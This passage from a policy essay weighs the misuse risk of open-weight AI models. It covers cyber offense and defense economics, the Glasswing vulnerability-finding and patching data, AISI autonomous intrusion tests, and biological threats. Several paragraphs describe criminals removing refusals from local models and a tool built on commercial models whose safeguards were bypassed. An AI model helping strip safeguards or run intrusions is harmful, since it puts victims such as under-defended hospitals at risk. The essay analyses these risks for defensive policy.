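If defences stop 99 percent of attempts, ten attempts a year produce one success per decade on average. If attempts rise to 1,000 a year and the defences stay the same, the average rises to ten successes a year. To return to one success per decade, the defences would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts, missing one in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

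If the people behind the 990 additional attempts each year are as skilled as those who were already trying, about ten of those attempts succeed. The newcomers may well be less skilled, since a high cost mostly holds back people with little money or skill. If the defences stop 99.9 percent of their attempts, about one succeeds each year. A capable model could narrow this gap by giving amateurs some of the skill they lack.

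How much the extra successes matter depends on the harm each one does. Suppose each successful fraud costs a bank $5,000 in refunds. An increase from 0.1 to ten successes a year raises its annual loss from $500 to $50,000, which it can absorb or insure. Its staff can also see how each thief got in and block that method. If each success killed a million people, nobody could refund the loss, and there might be no second chance to improve the defences. Even 0.1 successes a year would mean a 63 percent chance of at least one within ten years, so defences that stop 99 percent of attacks would have been inadequate before the open model appeared.

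The formula also gives only an average. Suppose an attacker tries to break into 1,000 hospitals, each with its own defences and a 1 percent chance of failing. About ten fail, and their neighbours can take the patients. Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals run the same software, and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that lets him into all of them. The average is still ten, but usually no hospital fails, and there is a 1 percent chance that they all fail together and nobody can take the patients. If 100 people search for the flaw independently, each with the same 1 percent chance, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one finds it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that having few AI suppliers creates such single points of failure, but shared software also creates them, however many companies supply the AI.

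### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) takes this reasoning to its extreme. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed such common materials from circulation, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other scientists would have rediscovered it. He expects that nihilists, extortionists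 and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

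A few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual and finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. Whether they can devastate civilisation depends on how easy an attack is and how much one attack destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team in the world would need to succeed.

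An open-weight model could move the world in this direction by doing the work of the skilled members of such a team. It would be a black ball by itself only if everything else the attack needed were about as easy to get as the model.

Bostrom discusses four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, including restricting technology and changing people's motives. He considers a general halt to technological development unrealistic and ruinous, but favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He expects little from changing motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily caused mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing person or many thousands. Counting doublings gives similar figures. A range from one to a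 thousand contains about ten doublings, and a range from one to a million about twenty. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within any of these doublings, halving the number of willing people helps in about a tenth or a twentieth of cases.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance, both far stronger than today's. Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems alert officers to suspicious activity. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1 percent of global output. He also describes milder measures for biology, such as vetting laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

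Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He also does not say whether the surveillance would be worth its dangers, which include helping despots suppress rebellion.

His argument gives limited support to a ban on open-weight models, because he regards attempts to stop dangerous information from spreading as a stopgap at best, and the same reasoning applies to weights that another developer could reproduce. But his argument is also a serious problem for resilience. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions and no protection against it existed, no realistic improvement in downstream defences would be enough. The remaining remedy, constant surveillance of everyone, restricts people far more than the licences and export controls that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

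### Whether intent and competence are scarce

One reply is that very few people both want to commit mass murder and are able to. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy.

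The record of unconventional weapons supports his view. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a University of Maryland database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by violent groups and individuals outside governments. It covers 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. The weapons are known to have killed 546 people, in 65 of those attacks. That is fewer than two deaths per attack, though the true number is probably higher because some reports gave no figures. Only 28 attacks involved biological agents, and since 2011 all of them have used toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000. Binder finds that the perpetrators generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills.

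Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, explain part of this rarity. They think some individuals almost certainly want to end humanity, because there are so many people. But an attack on that scale currently takes a group, and usually all of its members would have to share the aim. Few ideologies would lead them to it. Those that might are the belief that the world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, extreme forms of environmentalism, and the philosophical view that ending all life is justified because it would end suffering. They have seen no violent group adopt the last.

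Even groups with such aims have achieved far less than they wanted. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to bring about an apocalyptic war, but its best-known attack, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood that terrorists cause existential harm to be "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They define existential harm as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, so an attack that killed a million people could be considerably more likely.

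The small number of past attacks is a poor guide to how safe people would be with better AI. The database contains about eight attacks or attempts a year. At least 43 percent of them took place amid an insurgency, which suggests that many of the attackers had military aims. By Bostrom's estimate, over 8,000 people would gladly destroy civilisation, but if so, almost all of them have attempted nothing of this kind. The estimate may be much too high, or it may be right and these people may lack the skill, materials or companions. Both explanations fit the record. A capable open model would change little if the estimate is too high, but it could be very dangerous if these people exist and only lack the means.

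Some evidence suggests that difficulty holds people back. The database includes 32 abandoned plots, and plots with conventional weapons are known to have followed 12 of them. Those plotters still wanted to kill, so an easier path to an unconventional weapon might have kept at least some of them from switching. Kallenborn and Ackerman also point out that progress in biotechnology lowers the skill needed to engineer a microorganism. Their argument about groups weakens if a model can replace the missing members. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists among potential perpetrators people such as school shooters, who want to kill as many others as possible before they die and who need no shared ideology.

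Technical training is also not always necessary to kill many people. Binder reports that 12 individuals with criminal motives each killed at least five people with such weapons, 203 in total. Only one was known to have an advanced education. Many of the criminal cases in a related database also involved insiders whose jobs gave them access to chemicals or facilities, which a chatbot cannot do.

The argument that few people want to cause harm is weak when applied to crime for profit. Greed is a common motive, and many people already commit extortion and fraud. Cheaper and more capable tools are likely to increase attempts at these crimes even if people's motives stay the same. But extortionists want their victims to survive and pay, which limits the harm they intend, though they may cause more than they intend.

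### Observed misuse of open models

Threat reports from 2026 show that criminals were interested in open-weight models but mostly disappointed by them. The most specific account is Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), which draws on discussions in criminal forums. Forum users of all skill levels were trying to run open models on their own machines to escape moderation and account bans. Their advice rarely went beyond basic settings, and they talked about fine-tuning more than they did it. A seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Even people with openly malicious aims generally went back to commercial models.

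Forum users estimated that training a good unrestricted model of their own would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months. This is far more than the cost of removing refusals because they also wanted the model to perform well and needed hardware to run it. Their low opinion of local models is weak evidence about the best open models of late 2026, since the two local models that Check Point Research names date from 2023.

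Google's threat intelligence team found that Xanthorox, a tool sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed, so a service that looks like an altered open model may not be one. According to Lawfare, by mid-2026 open models were helping expert users work faster and find more vulnerabilities, but attackers could not simply ask one to run a fully automated campaign. Lawfare's example of a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies involved two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

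Security companies report the same acceleration in AI misuse generally. Cyble's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that AI sped up attackers in the operations that defenders had disrupted, but found no evidence that it gave them abilities they could not otherwise obtain. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes individuals increasingly running automated tools on their own machines, which makes them less dependent on underground networks. Both companies sell protection against such attackers and so have a commercial reason to stress the threat, which makes Cyble's finding about abilities somewhat more credible.

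The clearest harm from open models so far is sexual imagery. Bernardi and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that people had used these models to make fake intimate pictures of real people and images of child sexual abuse. Making such images takes no materials and hardly any skill, which is consistent with the cost formula. The harm can be small by Bostrom's standard and still be impossible for the victim to undo.

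Nobody knows how common the misuse of open models is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that AI-generated fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Data on open models are even scarcer because no company has records of what people do with a downloaded copy. The published cases therefore overrepresent closed models. Check Point Research adds that the most capable criminals leave far fewer traces in open forums. Given this evidence, altered open models are unlikely to have caused an obvious wave of successful attacks by early 2026, but a few skilled users could easily have gone unnoticed.

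Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. For frauds that a bank can refund, waiting does relatively little harm and produces better data. But for an attack that could kill a million people, governments might not have clear data until one happens.

### Where society can intervene

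Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI model to the damage it does into five stages. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write targeted phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when he gets into the company's systems. The wider impact comes later, if he sells the stolen designs to a foreign state that builds the weapon or learns its weaknesses.

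Safeguards in the model and limits on release act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues focus on what can still be done once the capability has spread, and divide these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker. The manufacturer can hide its staff's names and contact details, and the state can make punishment more likely. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by letting only a few employees open the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. The manufacturer could have planted misleading documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what he bought. After an attack on a power grid, hospitals with backup generators can keep working while engineers follow a rehearsed plan to restart the grid.

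Expected harm is the expected number of successes multiplied by the harm per success, and each of these categories lowers one part of it. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the share missed, and remedy lowers the harm per success. If attempts rise from 10 to 1,000, defence alone would have to stop 99.99 percent of them to keep expected harm the same, which may be impossible, but moderate improvements in all three can achieve the same result. Suppose avoidance cuts the attempts to 200, defences stop 99.8 percent of those, and remedy reduces the harm of each success to a quarter. Expected successes are then 0.4 a year, and they cause as much harm in total as 0.1 successes did before.

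The framework helps people find such measures, but it isn't evidence that they work. Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of their examples. They also present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt. Adaptation is often slow. Societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

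The three parts are less interchangeable for mass killing, because remedy cannot reverse deaths, although it can save many of the sick in an epidemic if hospitals have treatments ready. If remedy contributed nothing, avoidance and defence alone would have to offset the hundredfold rise in attempts, for example by each improving tenfold. The threat of punishment would do little to achieve this, since Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people it does not deter. Avoidance would have to come mainly from preventing them from getting the necessary materials and equipment.

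## Whether cyber defenders can keep pace

If cheap steering of open models brings more attackers, defences have to stop a larger share of attempts to keep the number of successes constant. Many cyberattacks exploit vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let an attacker do something its owner never intended, such as copy a hospital's patient records. To close a vulnerability, someone has to find it, the software's maker has to write and distribute a fix (a patch), and the hospital has to install it. AI has made finding flaws many times faster, but it has sped up patch writing much less evenly, and there is little sign that it has sped up installation. Software makers with enough engineers can probably keep pace, but organisations that install patches late are likely to become easier targets.

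### Finding flaws

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence that automated flaw-finding favours defenders comes largely from fuzzing. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, because they search on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they became a standard part of defence. Organisations concerned with defence paid for much of the development, and a company that tests its own software has deeper access to it than an outsider does.

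On the early internet, worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds took down leading online shops and search engines. Companies responded with automated testing, safer browsers and operating systems, better patching, and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers completely upset the balance between attack and defense for a short time, and that government action might have reduced the harm.

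Fuzzing is a good precedent for finding flaws but a weaker one for the rest of an attack. A fuzzer typically shows that some input crashes a program, and a skilled person must then work out whether an attacker could exploit the crash. The newest AI models can do some of that work. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed commentators in April 2026, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built a working attack on it. The attack could have let a criminal run a fake banking website that looked genuine to visitors. Defenders had no special access to the code in this case, because wolfSSL is open source.

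Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the wolfSSL case and reports on the company's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders before the public could use such a model. About 50 organisations that maintain important software took part. In the first weeks they found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

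*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a later version of Firefox. Some of the increase may be due to a larger search as well as a better model.

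Attackers do not publish such counts, but someone with an equally skilled open-weight model could run the same search on the same public code. Whether defenders can keep pace therefore depends on what happens when both sides search harder.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a contest over zero days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average he ends up with:

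*zero days = A × (N − D) / N*

Neither side can find more than *N* flaws. For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results when both sides make the same effort:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker gets | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 80 | 16 | 5 |
| 95 | 4.75 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

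When each side finds only ten of 100 flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can still use about nine. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws. After that, it helps the defender, who has already found most of the flaws the attacker discovers. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps that an attacker can concentrate on, but a large enough one covers the whole border.

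An attacker often needs only one way in. Fixing half the flaws only doubles the attacker's work, while fixing 95 percent multiplies it by 20, so most of the protection comes from fixing the last few flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss an objection by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that defenders gain little from hunting for flaws because attackers would probably not have found the same ones. The model supports his argument when defenders put in little effort, since fixing ten flaws reduces the number an attacker can use only from ten to nine, but not once defenders can find most of the flaws that exist. Even then, defenders must find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones by adding features. The basic model leaves out these new flaws.

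AI tools might help defenders sooner if attackers' and defenders' tools tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a tool finds 80 of a program's 100 flaws, and the software's maker fixes all 80 before an attacker runs the same tool. The attacker gets 16 working flaws on average if each run finds a random 80, but none if every run finds the same 80. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender, and there is some evidence that it occurs. VulnCheck, a company that tracks the exploitation of software flaws, describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security firm AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI tools.

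A defender who searches first with the same tool can therefore remove most or all of what an attacker would find, but only on machines that receive the patches. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the program and 200 of them haven't installed the patches. The attacker has at most 16 working flaws to use against the 800 patched hospitals, but all 80 against the other 200. Those 200 may be worse off than if nobody had searched, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't cover this danger, since it treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender has found it.

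### Writing the patches

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were both real and serious.

The maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to them, of which they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. AI has also added to their work by making it easy for people to send them worthless bug reports.

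Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because software makers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained. That expectation can be checked against later figures. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list that quotes the company's public tally, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Both sets cover flaws of every severity in open-source software.

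| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws.

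That calculation probably makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic sends many reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also decide some real flaws are not worth fixing, and fix others without announcing it. But the model had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside reviewers had examined only 6,376. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and that it has not yet had the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

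Outside experts have found problems with Anthropic's numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard in September with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them, which is further evidence that separate searches overlap. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withholds the details.

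Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its model is powerful, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities. But Anthropic and Garrity agree that finding flaws has outpaced fixing them, and Garrity's lower count makes the gap larger.

Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, about 700 a week, using a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7 that can propose patches. Open-source maintainers patched about 23 a week of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them between May and November. The comparison is rough, because the two groups differ in size and the flaws may differ in difficulty. Anthropic plausibly attributes the gap to companies being able to change their own code at once, whereas open-source fixes usually have to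 wait for a volunteer. Those delays affect companies too, because much commercial software contains open-source components. When it later announced an expansion of Glasswing, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

While defenders write the patch for a flaw, an attacker who has found it has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. According to Anthropic, models like Mythos make writing exploits much faster and cheaper too, though the company does not say by how much. Maintainers also have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker can stop after one working exploit.

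### Getting the patches installed

Distributing a patch over the internet costs little, and AI has mainly increased the number of patches. One release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual, and Microsoft expects the number it releases to keep growing for some time. Customers whose machines update automatically benefit, but a hospital that first has to check whether an update will stop the computer that runs its scanner has more work for the same staff. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the software's maintainers have released a fix, even though many users may not have installed it.

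The sooner attackers exploit published flaws, the less time a hospital has to install patches. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. The evidence appeared a median of 80 days after a flaw was published, down from 120 in 2025. For 23.4 percent of the flaws, it appeared on or before the day of publication. That share was 28.9 percent in 2025 and 23.6 percent in 2024, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so it has not risen steadily.

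VulnCheck's breakdown by age gives a rough idea of what faster installation would achieve. If a patch is available on the day of publication, the share of these flaws that a hospital closes before the first known exploitation depends on its speed as follows:

| When the hospital installs patches | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 77% |
| After a month | 61% |
| After a year | 30% |

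A hospital that cuts its patching time from a year to a month gains 31 percentage points of protection, about twice what it would gain by going from a month to a day. Slow organisations could therefore protect themselves considerably without patching as fast as a bank. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because attackers may exploit a flaw for some time before anyone notices, and some patches come late.

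The American cybersecurity agency CISA has told federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. The directive does not bind private hospitals or town schools, and extending it to them would not give them the staff to comply.

So far, the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has grown more slowly than the number published. Exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10 percent from the previous half-year, while published ones rose by 45 percent. VulnCheck also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI, and knew of attacks using 14 of them. That rate, 1.3 percent, is close to the rate for vulnerabilities in general. VulnCheck concludes that, for now, giving defenders access to more advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

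This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the evidence is incomplete. The 1,061 flaws are ones that researchers reported. Criminals who find flaws with open-weight models don't report them as AI discoveries, so the figure is weak evidence of what attackers find for themselves. Exploitation also often comes to light months or years after a flaw is published. VulnCheck finds that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has held steady at about 200, but the security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that confirmed exploitation of newly published serious flaws roughly doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146 cases.

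Data on the weakest organisations are scarcer. Kapoor and Narayanan call hospitals, schools, power grids and small agencies under-defended but give no figures on how late they patch. VulnCheck sorts exploited flaws by type of software, not by type of victim. Tenable (2026), a security company that supplied data for Verizon's annual report on breaches, says the gap between the disclosure of flaws and their repair is widening across organisations and that security teams are overwhelmed. VulnCheck's data also offer indirect evidence of late patching, since about 30 percent of the exploited flaws were more than a year old when the first sign of exploitation appeared. Attackers would have little reason to use such old flaws if nearly everyone had patched them.

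Kapoor and Narayanan propose extending AI-assisted red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) to these organisations, along with bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. This could find problems that software patches wouldn't fix, such as weak passwords and badly configured machines. But a hospital that already can't keep up with its patches would mostly get a longer list of problems. It needs someone to fix them, and the Glasswing figures suggest that extra money would do the most good if spent on fixing.

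### What AI agents can do inside a network

An attacker who gets into a hospital's network through an unpatched machine usually has to move between machines to reach something valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can do this on their own. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in vulnerabilities. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete.

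AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expects that a higher limit would produce better results.

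The simulated networks were much easier targets than a well-run company's network. They were small, and the agent started with network access. AISI says they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

Alarms matter especially because agents can easily retry a failed attack. If each attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. But on a bank's network, the first failed attempt might alert someone who shuts the attacker out. A rural hospital with no one watching its network is closer to the simulation, so the test results are more worrying for such hospitals than for banks.

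AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks that each test one skill, such as taking apart a program to find out how it works. To find how long the tasks take a human expert, it timed experts on just over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time with 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was a task that would take an expert 16 minutes.

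In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, based on models released since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024.

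AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. The token limit also makes the results understate what the models can do. And an agent that can handle tasks twice as long will not necessarily break into twice as many hospitals. Still, the results make it hard to argue that attackers will need skilled people for every step of an intrusion.

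Both of these models are closed, but in July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the closed frontier in cyber ability, which it had measured at 6 to 10 months for 2025 releases. Filtering training data is unlikely to keep this ability out of open models because, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees the ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

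### Which defences scale with cheap attacks

Some defences cost about the same however many attacks arrive, while others require work for every attack. Suppose a hospital's technician spends half an hour on each suspicious event. Ten events a year take five hours, and 1,000 take 500 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time job. An offline backup costs the same in both cases. When attacks become cheap, the hospital should shift its spending towards defences like the backup.

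Automatic updates are the best example of a defense that requires no work from users. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw in Firefox, every user whose browser updates itself gets the fix, including a school with no security staff. The software maker does the skilled work once for everyone. The main drawback is that a bad update can break many machines at once, which is why hospitals hesitate to use automatic updates for medical equipment. An attacker who takes over the update system could also reach every customer. For browsers and office computers, these risks are usually smaller than the risk of staying unpatched for months.

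Defenders can remove most memory errors at once by rewriting code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, instead of fixing them one by one while attackers look for the next. In older languages such as C, these errors can let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch, and attackers can often use this to take control. By the dashboard's labels, memory errors account for 65 of the 95 vulnerability records that Anthropic had listed individually by November.

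That share overstates how much memory-safe code would help in practice, because many of the projects Anthropic scanned are written in C or the related language C++. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data were in website management systems, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. These add-ons mostly use PHP, which already prevents ordinary memory errors. The only Glasswing flaw that VulnCheck had seen attackers exploit by July 2026 wasn't a memory error either. It let outsiders read the database of the publishing platform Ghost by inserting commands into a request. Rewriting old software also takes good programmers years, so memory safety takes little extra work mainly in new code.

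Network separation limits what an attacker can reach after getting in. A hospital can keep its scanners on a network that office computers cannot contact, so a clerk who opens a malicious email does not expose them. In a simulation like AISI's, an agent that has to complete 32 steps in a row might find no route past the first few. An expert has to design the separation, and staff have to resist making exceptions for convenience, but it then works against any number of attackers and against flaws that nobody has found yet. Requiring a second proof of identity at login also helps against undiscovered flaws, and Anthropic recommends it because it doesn't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

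Backups reduce the harm of an attack that gets past a hospital's other defences. They must be offline, or the attacker can destroy them too, and the hospital has to practise restoring them. They don't stop a criminal from threatening to publish stolen patient records.

Defenders still need skilled people to review reported flaws, write patches for old code, investigate alarms and remove intruders, and detailed logs help only if someone reads them. AI may take over part of this work. At a bank in Project Glasswing, for example, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email. Open-weight models could make such help affordable for smaller organisations. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should show more clearly how attackers fare against them.

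Equipment that no longer receives patches is harder to protect, because faster discovery and better patching don't help it. In 2026 CISA issued a separate directive to federal agencies about unsupported devices at the edge of a network, such as old routers and firewalls. VulnCheck reports that attackers still target edge devices heavily. A hospital has to replace an unsupported firewall, but it can either replace an unsupported scanner or isolate it from everything else. If governments want to rely on resilience, they will have to pay for much of this in places that cannot afford it.

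## Whether biological defences can keep pace

Deaths in an epidemic cannot be undone, whereas a hospital that patches its computers too late can often restore them from a backup. But a biological attacker, unlike a hacker, needs materials, laboratory equipment and hands-on skill, none of which a downloaded model supplies. For now these obstacles probably stop most novices, even those with an open-weight model. The defences that would be needed if the obstacles shrank are weaker. Checks on DNA orders have large gaps, and most protection against an outbreak works only if it is already in place.

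### Obstacles outside the computer

A hacker can test an exploit on his own copy of a program, see within seconds whether it works, and then use it against thousands of hospitals at almost no extra cost. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to buy supplies, keep cells or microbes alive, and wait days or weeks to learn that a step has failed, often without learning why, and he can infect himself in the process. Some of the skill, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

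These obstacles reduce the number of successful biological attacks, but a single one can do far more harm than a cyberattack. When malware spreads, owners can disconnect their machines until a patch arrives. When a disease spreads, people cannot stay apart for long, and a vaccine has to reach billions of them. Some biological weapons, such as toxins, do not spread from person to person and harm only those directly exposed.

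In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they think bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already widely available online. They argue that existing defences, such as limits on access to dangerous materials and equipment, would therefore also work against attackers who use AI. They would be glad if fear of AI led governments to spend more on preventing pandemics, which many people consider badly underfunded, but they think putting AI-specific measures first would be highly counterproductive.

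The central point is sound, because a company that refuses to sell a dangerous stretch of DNA stops the buyer regardless of who or what advised him. But the argument holds only if existing controls are good and would remain good enough if AI helped more people get as far as placing an order. The comparison with the internet is also incomplete, since an AI model can suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph and a web page cannot.

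### What AI adds in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

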